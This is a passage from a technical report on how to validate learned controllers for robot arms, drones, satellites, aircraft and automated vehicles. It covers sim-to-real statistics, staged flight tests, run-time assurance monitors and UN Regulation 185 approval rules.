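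Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to a real robot arm, using a method they called SureSim. They tested two policies that pick up objects and put them somewhere else. The first was a diffusion policy, which forms each movement by starting with a random one and gradually removing the noise. It was trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The second was π0, a general-purpose policy that follows written instructions, which the team had trained further on seven objects.

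The team tested the policies on about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. The additional simulated trials used up to 700 objects from an existing library for the diffusion policy and about 2,100 for π0. Scores included partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

To make the pairs agree more closely, the team used the same random seed for the real and simulated runs. It also replaced each single simulated run with the average of 20 runs that started from different positions within a 2-centimetre square. When a grasp could easily succeed or fail, the result of one simulated run is mostly chance, but the average of 20 gives a rough estimate of how likely the grasp is to succeed.

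The standard error formula above is reliable only for large samples. Badithela and colleagues instead used a confidence interval developed by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is valid for any number of trials as long as the scores have known limits. The method tests each possible value m of the true average with an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets half of it on scores above m and half on scores below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever turning one unit into ten. The method rules out every m for which either half grows to ten units, and the remaining values form a 90% confidence interval.

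Each comparison used 60 paired trials, and the team repeated it with 100 random selections of the data. It then worked out how many real trials would have given an equally narrow interval without simulation:

| Policy | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
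| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, the interval's width shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken about 82 of them, since the width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of trials. Each real trial averaged five runs with one object, so the 60 trials actually used still required 300 runs.

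The savings in real trials are smaller than the reduction in variance would imply. By the large-sample formula, halving the variance should nearly halve the number of real trials. But an interval that is guaranteed for small samples has to allow for the full range of possible values, which is wider for the difference between two scores than for a single score.

The guarantee also assumes that the additional simulated objects come from the same distribution as the paired ones. The experiment met this assumption only approximately, because the additional objects came from a separate library. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The correction treats this difference as chance in the choice of real objects and lowers the estimate from 0.825 to about 0.78. If the library objects were instead drawn from a harder distribution, the corrected estimate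 is too low for the real objects. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

The result with no savings is the most relevant to safety. π0 had an average real score of 0.983 from the three easier positions, and the simulator could not predict which few trials would go badly. A controller that is nearly ready for deployment should also fail rarely, so simulated trials may not reduce the number of real trials its developers need.

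A related method, control variates, scales the simulated outcomes according to how well they correlate with the real ones. This can limit the harm from a poor simulator, but the method's usual confidence intervals are not guaranteed to hold for small samples. Badithela and colleagues tested these intervals using a second simulator in place of reality, which let them estimate the true average closely. The intervals tended to miss that average more often as the number of simulated trials grew.

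### Betting on the next real trial

Simulated outcomes can also help without entering the estimate. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, 2026) uses them only to decide how much weight to give each real outcome.

Before each real trial, their algorithm uses simulated data to predict whether the next score will be above or below the current estimate. It then places a bet between 0 and 1, with larger bets for more certain predictions. The new estimate is the average of all the real scores so far, weighted by their bets. If every bet is 1, this is the ordinary average.

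Suppose landings score between 0 and 1, and the drone's first real landing scores only 0.2, with a bet of 0.3. The simulators suggest that most landings score about 0.8, so the algorithm bets 0.9 that the next score will be higher. If that landing does score 0.8, the estimate is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8)/1.2, or 0.65. The ordinary average is 0.5, because it gives the unusual first score as much weight as the second.

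The algorithm also keeps a running total called wealth. A correct prediction adds the distance between the new score and the old estimate, multiplied by the bet, and a wrong prediction subtracts the same amount. Steady growth in wealth is evidence that the predictions are better than chance. The algorithm sets the size of each bet by the Kelly rule from gambling theory, roughly the expected payoff divided by its variance. It draws its predictions from a bank of randomised simulators and gives more weight to the simulators that have predicted well.

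Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the ordinary average if and only if the weighting reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces. They report that the method beat ordinary averaging in estimating how accurately a real robot arm placed objects, even though the "simulators" were synthetic distributions unrelated to the arm. This is plausible because the algorithm needs only rough information about where scores are likely to lie relative to the current estimate, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a simulator that predicts how scores differ from trial to trial.

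The bias is a serious drawback in a safety case, however. If the first landing scored 0.2 because of a real weakness that the simulators leave out, the algorithm has reduced the weight of the one trial that revealed it. An approval body would also want an upper bound on the failure rate, and a smaller expected squared error doesn't provide one.

### Ranking policies and predicting success rates

Many developers use simulation to choose between policies, which only requires the simulator to rank them correctly, whereas a safety case requires the simulated failure rate itself to be accurate. Most paired studies of robot arms focus on ranking and report both the Pearson correlation between policies' simulated and real success rates and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, the MMRV takes the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the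 simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all policies. Swapping two policies that succeed 70% and 68% of the time adds little to the MMRV, but swapping policies that succeed 90% and 20% of the time adds a lot.

As with the half-speed gusts, the correlation can be perfect even when the simulator's error is large, and so can the MMRV. Suppose three versions of the drone's controller fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of real landings, but in only 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.04% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, yet the simulator understates the failure rate a hundredfold.

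*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), an early and influential study of ranking, introduced a set of simulated environments called SIMPLER. The study compared policies in over 1,500 paired evaluations, with two robots and eight families of tasks, and found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. *Sim-as-eval* (2026), a set of reading notes, gives an average correlation of 0.924 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.056 for one of the robots. According to the notes, Li and colleagues fitted the simulated arm's motor control to recorded movements and placed photographs of the real scene behind the simulated arm.

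The same notes include a warning about a policy that scored 0% in simulation and 94% in reality. The real figure is correct, at 47 successes in 50 trials, but the results table in the original source, *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), shows 6 successes in 50 simulated trials, or 12%. The policy was Open-π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, and the task was to put a toy eggplant in a sink.

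Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on four tasks, both in SIMPLER and on a real arm. The table below shows the success rates of Open-π0, with the correlation across all six policies calculated from the published counts:

| Task | Open-π0 in simulation | Open-π0 in reality | Correlation across six policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 68% | 48% | 0.94 |
| Close a drawer | 48% | 90% | 0.27 |
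| Move the eggplant to a basket | 90% | 14% | 0.13 |
| Move the eggplant to the sink | 12% | 94% | 0.85 |

In the last task, the simulated success rate was wrong by 82 percentage points, but the correlation was still 0.85 and the MMRV was 0. Open-π0 was by far the best policy in reality and also came first in simulation, although its simulated success rate was only 12%. Simulation would therefore have led to the right choice of policy for that task but a very poor prediction of its success rate.

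Zhou and colleagues had to build some of these simulated tasks by following SIMPLER's instructions, so faults in their versions may explain part of the error. But the basket task was SIMPLER's own, and the simulator greatly overestimated performance on it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others, which is a further reason to revalidate a simulator for each new policy.

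### The successors to SIMPLER

Newer simulators reproduce the look of real scenes more closely. *POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a few minutes of video into a three-dimensional simulated scene, usually in less than an hour. Unlike SIMPLER, it can show the view from a camera on the robot's moving wrist, which many current policies need. Across 600 real and more than 93,000 simulated trials, the correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.83. The simulated results had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots.

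Jain and colleagues improved the correlation by briefly training the policies on simulated demonstrations so that the policies could cope with simulated images. The policies tested in simulation therefore differed slightly from those that ran on the real robot. This is acceptable for ranking policies, but in a safety case the developers would also have to show that the extra training had not changed how the policy fails.

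The choice of simulator can also affect the ranking. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares several simulators with the same real trials, in which disturbances affected the robot or its surroundings. *Sim-as-eval* gives rank correlations of 0.70, 0.58 and 0.40 for the three simulators, where 1 means the same order as in reality. Only one simulator ranked the disturbances correctly by how much harm they did. Ten simulated demonstrations per task raised the best correlation to 0.875, but twenty made the match worse.

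These comparisons used 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones, but only five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance. If a policy succeeds in four out of five trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 28% to over 99%. Pooling many such results can still produce a useful ranking, but five trials are too few to show much about how one policy performs under one type of disturbance.

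*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a learned video model. The model receives the first camera image and the robot's actions, and generates a video of what should happen next. GPT-5, a language model that can interpret images, then judges whether the task succeeded. For six policies with 90 trials each, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation extends down to about 0.85.

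The design is also easier than a closed-loop test, because the actions appear to come from the matching real trials, in which the policy was reacting to real images. The study therefore shows that the model can predict the outcome of known actions, but not whether the policy would choose the same actions when reacting to generated images. A developer would need to know this to replace real trials. Jain and colleagues found that the openly available video models they tested did not reliably predict physical contact.

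### Averages that hide large errors

Open-π0's results also show how an average can hide errors. On each of its two eggplant tasks, the simulated success rate was wrong by more than 75 percentage points, but in opposite directions. Over both tasks, Open-π0 succeeded in 51% of simulated trials and 54% of real ones, so the totals alone would make the simulator look accurate.

*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) argues that developers should therefore report how the gap varies between scenarios. The gap averaged 12 points over the drone's 50 paired landings. Suppose the eight landings that failed only in reality were all among the 15 with the strongest gusts, and the two that failed only in simulation were among the other 35. The simulator would then have been 53 points too optimistic in strong gusts and 6 points too pessimistic in lighter wind.

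The difference matters if the drone moves to a windier site. If half the landings there have strong gusts, the correction should be about −24 points instead of −12. The developers would calculate this by estimating the gap separately for each scenario and weighting each estimate by how often that scenario occurs at the new site.

However, each of these estimates uses only part of the data. The estimated gap in strong gusts, based on 15 landings, has a standard error of about 13 points. The developers could fly more landings in strong gusts and fewer in light wind, then use the same weights to correct for the imbalance. Badithela and colleagues suggest extending SureSim in a similar way, by running more real trials where the simulator is least accurate.

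### Rare and dangerous failures

Nearly all this evidence comes from robot arms that move small objects on a table. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tests four-legged robots in a different simulator from the one used for training, to predict how well they will walk in reality. In the arm studies, a failure usually means the robot dropped an object or left a drawer open. The success rates don't distinguish a harmless miss from a movement that could injure someone.

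Some test procedures even exclude the more dangerous events from the results. Zhou and colleagues automated their real trials so that the robot could run day and night, with one trained model to judge success and another to reset the scene. When the arm hit something hard enough to stop a motor, the system restarted the motor, repeated the trial, and left the interrupted trial out of the results. This is reasonable for comparing how well policies complete a task, but in a safety assessment the collisions would be among the most important findings.

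During the automated trials, the motors overheated after about eight hours of continuous use and the policy's success rate began to fall. A short test would have missed this. The team now pauses the robot for 20 minutes every six hours, which keeps the results consistent, but they no longer include the effect of overheating.

More paired trials of the same kind would not solve the problem of rare failures. Suppose the finished drone fails in 0.05% of simulated landings, and its developers make 50 paired landings. Most likely, every landing succeeds both in simulation and in reality. All the differences are then zero, and so are the correction and its estimated variance. After 10,000 simulated landings, the large-sample formula would give a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points, as if the simulator were known to be perfect. But 50 pairs without a disagreement are consistent, at 95%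 confidence, with a real drone that crashes in almost 6% of the landings that succeed in simulation.

SureSim's interval would avoid this mistake because it remains valid for small samples, but it would be several percentage points wide. To show that the drone crashes in fewer than 0.05% of the landings that the simulator counts as successes, the developers would need about 6,000 pairs without such a crash, by the rule of three. They would need the same number of real landings without a simulator.

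## Staged physical tests of learned controllers

Few developers can fly 6,000 real landings before release, so physical tests rarely establish a very low failure rate. But far fewer trials can expose errors in the simulator that nobody had thought of. Developers run the tests in stages so that such errors first appear where they do little harm.

### The stages and their stopping rules

Projects divide the stages differently. For the delivery drone, they might be:

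| Stage | What it adds | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Cheap trials of the finished code in every listed disturbance | The failure rate may exceed the target, or the finished code and the trained network give different commands |
| Real computer in the loop: the drone's own computer flies a simulated drone | Real processing times, rounding and data connections | Commands arrive later than in any simulated trial |
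| Restrained or low-energy trials: a tethered drone lands without a parcel in light wind | Real motors, sensors and air | The drone's motion falls outside the simulator's stated uncertainty, even if it lands safely |
| Supervised operation: a pilot can take over, and the permitted wind rises in steps | Disturbances that nobody chose | The pilot has to take over, or landings are clearly worse than predicted |
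| Wider release: a few drones at a few sites, then more | Wear, seasons and unfamiliar sites | A new kind of failure appears, or the failure rate exceeds the agreed limit |

Before a test flight, developers should write down the range of results they will accept. They should investigate any result outside that range, even if the flight ends safely and they may be tempted to ignore it. Suppose the simulator predicts that a tethered drone will drift by 15 to 25 centimetres, and it drifts by 45 but still lands on the pad. The simulator is wrong about something, and the error may grow in stronger wind, so the developers should find the cause before they remove the tether.

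After a stop, the developers return to the earliest stage that the repair affects. If they replace a slow data connection, they repeat the tests with the real computer. If they retrain the network, they start again from software simulation.

### A satellite controller trained only in simulation

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe what they believe is the first learned controller to turn a satellite in orbit. An earlier European project, HOPAS, planned such a test, but its full learned control loop never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

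The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and went into orbit in January 2025. It turns by speeding up or slowing down three reaction wheels, which makes its body rotate the opposite way. Once a second, the controller receives the satellite's estimated orientation, rotation and wheel speeds, and sends a command to each wheel. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its inputs include the two latest states and the last command, which give it information about how the satellite is responding.

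The reward favoured turning towards the target and staying pointed at it to within about 1 degree. The team first trained a base version, then trained it further under the limits that would apply in orbit. The second round took a billion simulated one-second steps, or almost 32 years of flight. The simulator varied the satellite's resistance to turning by 15% either way on each axis and its starting rotation by up to 5 degrees per second. It also varied how well the satellite's electromagnets cancelled its unwanted magnetism, which interacts with the Earth's magnetic field and slowly turns the satellite.

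To make the simulated sensors realistic, the team cooled a ground copy of the satellite's electronics in a vacuum chamber and recorded the sensor errors as the copy warmed up. The team then enlarged those errors by 20% for training. The network also had to run on the satellite's modest processor, where it needed about 38 milliseconds for each command, well within the one second available.

In its failure analysis, the team identified fast spinning as the main danger because it could strain the antennas and disrupt communication. A separate program, the Safety Cage, therefore switches the controller off if the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis or exceeds other limits. The satellite then tumbles without control, which is safe because its solar panels still collect enough power.

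The team also loosened the restrictions on the tests in orbit step by step. The first test took place on 30 October 2025, while the satellite was in contact with the ground. The base version turned the satellite to its target in 114 seconds and kept it within 1 degree of the target for the remaining 276 seconds of the test. The team later raised the limits on wheel speed and torque and ran sequences of up to 15 minutes without live supervision.

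The real satellite differed from the simulator in several ways:

- After the wheels were switched on, each could take up to about 20 seconds to respond, with a different delay each time.
- Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes ignored commands for several seconds and then suddenly jumped.
- Measured wheel speeds sometimes jumped, once by about 185 revolutions per minute, although the satellite's motion did not change.
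- The satellite's own magnetism was stronger than expected, and only one of its two sets of electromagnets was available to cancel it.

The training had not included any of the wheel faults. The team could have added them to the simulator and retrained the network, but they chose not to because they wanted to test whether the existing policy would still work.

The main comparison covers two series of turns in December 2025, one of seven largely identical turns and one of six different ones. A turn counted as settled once the error on every axis had stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds. The averages below come from the published times. For one simulated turn, the paper gives a settling time of 66 seconds, but the start and end times it lists are 96 seconds apart, so the table uses 96 seconds.

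| | Learned controller, simulated | Learned controller, in orbit | Classical controller, in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated turns that settled | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Average time to settle | 34 s | 66 s | 71 s |
| Different turns that settled | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Average time to settle | 50 s | 87 s | 106 s |

The simulator predicted the final accuracy well, but the real satellite took almost twice as long to settle as predicted. Djebko and colleagues count this as a successful transfer, which is fair for a satellite that didn't need to settle quickly. A drone that took twice as long as predicted to correct itself might crash, so its developers should treat the same result as a reason to stop.

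The comparison with the classical controller is weaker evidence. That controller's designers had tuned it by hand for a mission whose strictest accuracy requirement was 17 degrees, and nobody retuned it for the test. It settled on every turn when the team relaxed the limit to 2 degrees. In the three repeated turns where both controllers met the 1-degree limit, the classical one took 66, 72 and 74 seconds and the learned one took 66, 96 and 74. The learned controller was therefore more accurate but not clearly faster, and its commands were more abrupt.

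The accuracy figures also depend on the satellite's own gyroscopes. InnoCube has no star tracker to check its orientation independently, so a slow gyroscope drift could turn the satellite away from its target without appearing in the results.

Even if the 13 turns were independent, 13 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 21% at 95% confidence. The turns were not fully independent, because each series took place in a single session. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, so the turns don't show whether it would have worked. *World Premiere in Space* (2025), which the University of Würzburg published in November, before either series of turns, claims that AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions".

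### A Cessna controller that learned in flight

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports failures as well as successes in tests of a learned controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small jet that Delft University of Technology operates with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The controller had to make the aircraft pitch or roll at a requested rate.

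This controller learned during the flight, so the tests do not measure how well a policy trained in simulation transfers to an aircraft. In the first 20 seconds of a typical trial, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a simple linear model to the aircraft's response. It then used reinforcement learning to reduce the error in the pitch or roll rate. In later trials, the model and the controller kept updating throughout.

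Simulation helped the team choose the settings for this learning process. A search algorithm looked for the combination of model errors, within limits such as 10% for several aerodynamic coefficients, that made the controller perform worst. The team then adjusted the controller to perform better under those errors. It also converted the controller into the code that would run on the aircraft and checked that the two versions behaved alike.

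The next planned stage was to run this code in real time against a simulated aircraft. The team skipped it because the aircraft model was not available in the required form. It went straight to ground tests with the aircraft's real sensors and control surfaces, and then to flight:

| Campaign | Trials | Trials that did not meet the specification |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 |
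| December 2023 | 15 | 2 |

In two of the November failures, the learned model had the wrong sign, so it predicted the aircraft would respond in the opposite direction. A test with the real computer in the loop is designed to expose such errors, but it would have missed these if they arose from real flight data.

The December failures are more informative about the controller's limits. The controller coped when the crew lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps to 15 degrees while it was active. It failed in both trials in which the crew then extended the flaps to 40 degrees. When the flaps were at 40 degrees before it started, it met the specification but oscillated slightly. A sensible stopping rule would limit further tests to the smaller flap changes until the team understood why those trials had failed.

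However, the pass criterion was loose. Two trials with an "oscillatory response" counted as successes, while a third counted as a failure. The team also left four of its 15 requirements untested, including performance in wind and turbulence and after an engine failure. The project aimed to help aircraft survive unexpected faults, and changes to the flaps and landing gear were only a mild substitute for such faults.

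In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Neumark (2025) has since studied a controller trained in advance for the same aircraft, and emulated its transfer from simulation to reality.

### Learned pilots in an F-16

The US Air Force tested learned controllers at much higher speeds in the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. Defense Daily reports 12 flights with AI agents between 1 and 16 December 2022. The agents came from programmes of the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the US defence research agency. They were learned flight controllers and did not use language models.

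In 2023, DARPA's agents flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the tests became more dangerous in steps, from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

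At 1,200 miles per hour, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. If the two aircraft approached each other at that speed, a safety pilot would have had very little time to correct an error at the closest point. The preparation and the distance rules therefore mattered at least as much as the switch.

Kohler also reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, so the flights were not 21 trials of the same system. The account, which the Air Force published itself, does not include the number of dogfights or how often the agents broke a safety rule. It shows that learned controllers can fly such manoeuvres under supervision, but it does not provide enough data to calculate a failure rate.

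DARPA reports further dogfight tests in 2024. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot objected that the X-62A tests lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents. Later flights addressed part of this criticism. According to DefenseScoop, the aircraft has made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin tests missile evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes a company statement that agents trained to evade missiles have flown more than 100 test points, or planned test conditions. The company calls this "robust sim-to-real transfer", but the number of test points doesn't show how often the agents succeeded.

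### Balloons and racing drones

*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare et al., 2020) describes a learned controller for the balloons that Loon, an Alphabet company, used to provide internet access. The balloons could not steer, so the controller moved them up or down to find a wind that would keep them near a ground location. Wind forecasts are often wrong, so Bellemare's team trained the controller on past wind data with random errors added.

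In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the learned controller kept balloons in range better than Loon's existing controller. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration because it compares the new controller with a serious alternative in real winds. But a bad decision usually left a balloon out of range for a time, which is much less dangerous than a bad decision just before landing. Alphabet announced Loon's closure in January 2021 for commercial reasons, so the controller could not build a longer service record. Google researchers later released an open simulator based on the same task.

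The main disturbances to a racing drone last fractions of a second. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) presented Swift, a system that had to estimate its drone's position from a shaking camera while flying fast enough for small errors in the simulated aerodynamics to matter. The team measured the position and aerodynamic errors in real flights, added them to the simulator and trained the policy further.

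Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Eight of its ten defeats involved collisions, four with the opponent and four with a gate. The controller therefore lost almost a third of its races through collisions, which is acceptable in racing but not in deliveries. The races took place indoors, without wind. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi, which showed that such results were possible outside a team's own laboratory.

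### How much case reports can prove

A successful physical test proves that a learned controller can work outside its simulator. Estimating how often a controller would fail is much harder, partly because teams are more likely to publish successes. Suppose 20 teams each build a controller that fails in 20% of flights, and each team makes ten flights. The chance of ten flights without a failure is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so about two teams will have a perfect record. If only those two publish, readers will see 20 successes in 20 flights. Registering the number of trials in advance and publishing every result, as clinical researchers often do, would largely prevent this.

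Published tests also tend to take place in mild conditions, which is reasonable when a team has only one aircraft. But adding a disturbance can quickly change the result, as when the certified drone controller of Curcio and colleagues failed in the wind from a fan. A report should therefore state the strongest disturbance that occurred during the tests, and any safety claim should be limited to disturbances no stronger than that.

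A human who is ready to intervene makes the tests safer but the results harder to interpret. Suppose the drone makes 200 supervised landings and the pilot takes over three times. If the developers count the takeovers as failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4%. If they decide the pilot was just being cautious and count none, the bound falls to 1.5%. They could simulate what would have happened without the takeovers, but this would rely on the simulator that the flights were supposed to check. Counting every takeover as a failure is safer unless independent evidence shows that it was unnecessary.

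### Run-time assurance

A drone company can't employ a safety pilot for every delivery, but it can automate part of the pilot's role. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the machine's state and the learned controller's commands. If these could lead to danger, the monitor modifies the commands or switches to a simpler fallback controller.

The F-16 has used such a system to protect human pilots since 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up.

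The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. A state is safe only if the fallback can keep the machine out of danger from then on.

For the drone, the fallback could be to climb away from the pad. If the drone descends at speed v, reacts after a delay t and then accelerates upwards at a, it loses a height of

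vt + v²/(2a)

before it starts to climb. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it loses 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. The monitor must therefore hand over at least that far above the ground. If the drone has slowed to 0.5 metres per second, it needs only about 8 centimetres, so a gentle descent can remain recoverable almost until touchdown.

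This calculation doesn't involve the neural network, so engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback with conventional methods and need not repeat that work whenever they retrain the network. But the safety argument now depends on the monitor and the fallback. If a weak battery halves the drone's upward acceleration, the height loss at 2 metres per second rises from 0.7 metres to 1.2. A monitor still set for 0.7 metres will hand control to the fallback too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees derived from a model become invalid if the real machine deviates significantly from it.

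Flight tests of a more gradual system on the X-62A show the effect of such a deviation. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that repeatedly simulates what would happen if the fallback, a level 180-degree turn, took over immediately. It finds the smallest safety margin along that path, h, and mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

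The number β determines how early the fallback gains influence. If h is in feet and β is 0.01, the fallback's share is under 1% at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% when no margin remains.

In September 2024, a human pilot tested the system at 14 test points over five flights and tried to break its limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and outside the forbidden airspace. It briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because its real response to commands was more complicated than the monitor's model assumed. Singletary and colleagues still report a 100% success rate, and propose a wider margin or a better model to prevent the overshoot. The model also ignored wind. The aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

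These flights tested the system against a hostile human, whose errors may differ from a neural network's. The team's earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), supervised a network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The flight test plan in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) combines a neural network with run-time assurance and keeps a human safety pilot as the final safeguard.

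Run-time assurance can greatly reduce the number of trials that a safety case needs. Suppose the drone's developers want to show that it crashes in no more than one landing in 10,000. Without a monitor, they would need about 30,000 crash-free landings. With one, they could instead show that the learned controller needs rescuing in at most 1% of landings, and that the rescue fails at most 1% of the time. By the rule of three, each claim takes about 300 successful trials. Both bounds then hold together with at least 90% confidence, and multiplying them gives the target of 0.01%.

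For the second set of trials, the developers would send the drone bad commands to provoke a rescue. These rescues have to resemble the ones that will be needed in service. If the developers provoke all 300 in calm air, but the learned controller mostly fails in violent downdraughts, the result will be too optimistic, because a downdraught also makes it harder for the fallback to climb. The monitor and the learned controller may also share a sensor. If that sensor overstates the drone's height by a metre, the monitor will not intervene when it should.

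## Approval rules and records from service

After developers have judged their own evidence, an approval authority usually has to judge it again before the machine reaches the public, often with less knowledge of the system than the developers have. Road vehicles have the most complete rules for this review. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum, WP.29, adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

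### Two rules and one method

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale, and other countries that apply the regulation recognise the approval. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GTR 26 binds manufacturers only once a country has put it into national law.

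Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect about a month after adoption. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation, is not bound by it.

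Mutual recognition makes the first authority's judgement very important. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, records that Switzerland asked about the competence the draft requires of approval authorities. The British representative answered that the requirement applies only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that receive it. If that authority's assessors do not understand a simulator's weaknesses, no other country is required to check for the resulting mistake.

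Both rules require an automated vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk. Neither rule quantifies these requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the GTR relies on a safety case instead of a single performance metric. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, justifies its safety claims and reports problems afterwards.

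The absence of a fixed list of tests in the law suits learned controllers in one respect. A developer could train a controller until it passed the listed tests, and passing would then be little evidence of how it behaves in other conditions. The disadvantage is that two authorities can disagree about the same safety case, and the rules contain no figure to settle the matter.

| Evidence | What the manufacturer provides | What the authority does |
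|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Procedures for finding and handling risks over the vehicle's whole life | Audits them |
| Test environments | Evidence that simulators and other test facilities are credible for their use | Assesses the evidence |
| Safety case | Claims about safety, with results from virtual, track and road tests | Judges whether the results support the claims |
| Confirmatory tests | Access to the vehicle and the test tools | Chooses scenarios and compares the results |
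| In-service reporting | Data on performance and on serious occurrences | Reviews them after approval |

### Covering the operational domain

The manufacturer has to explain how it found its test scenarios and why they are enough. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the main paragraphs of the regulation. The scenarios must include ordinary driving, critical situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a dead sensor. Paragraph 7.3.2.14 requires the manufacturer to describe how it selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions. Under paragraph 7.3.2.16(a), it must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD stands for operational design domain.

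The coverage figure depends heavily on the metric. Six conditions, such as rain, light and traffic density, with five levels each again give 15,625 combinations, but a well-chosen set of only 25 tests can include every pair of levels. Those tests have 100% coverage if the metric counts pairs, but 0.16% if it counts full combinations. Both metrics are defensible, and the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes do not rule out either. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the dangerous cases arise when two conditions coincide or only when more than two do. Even full coverage would not give a failure rate, for the same reason as in the J-turn trials.

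Real-world driving is one of the three kinds of test that the regulation combines, and paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 requires the authority to verify that the coverage of all three together supports the safety case. Foretellix summarises the regulation as "miles driven is not evidence", but none of the paragraphs it quotes supports a claim that strong.

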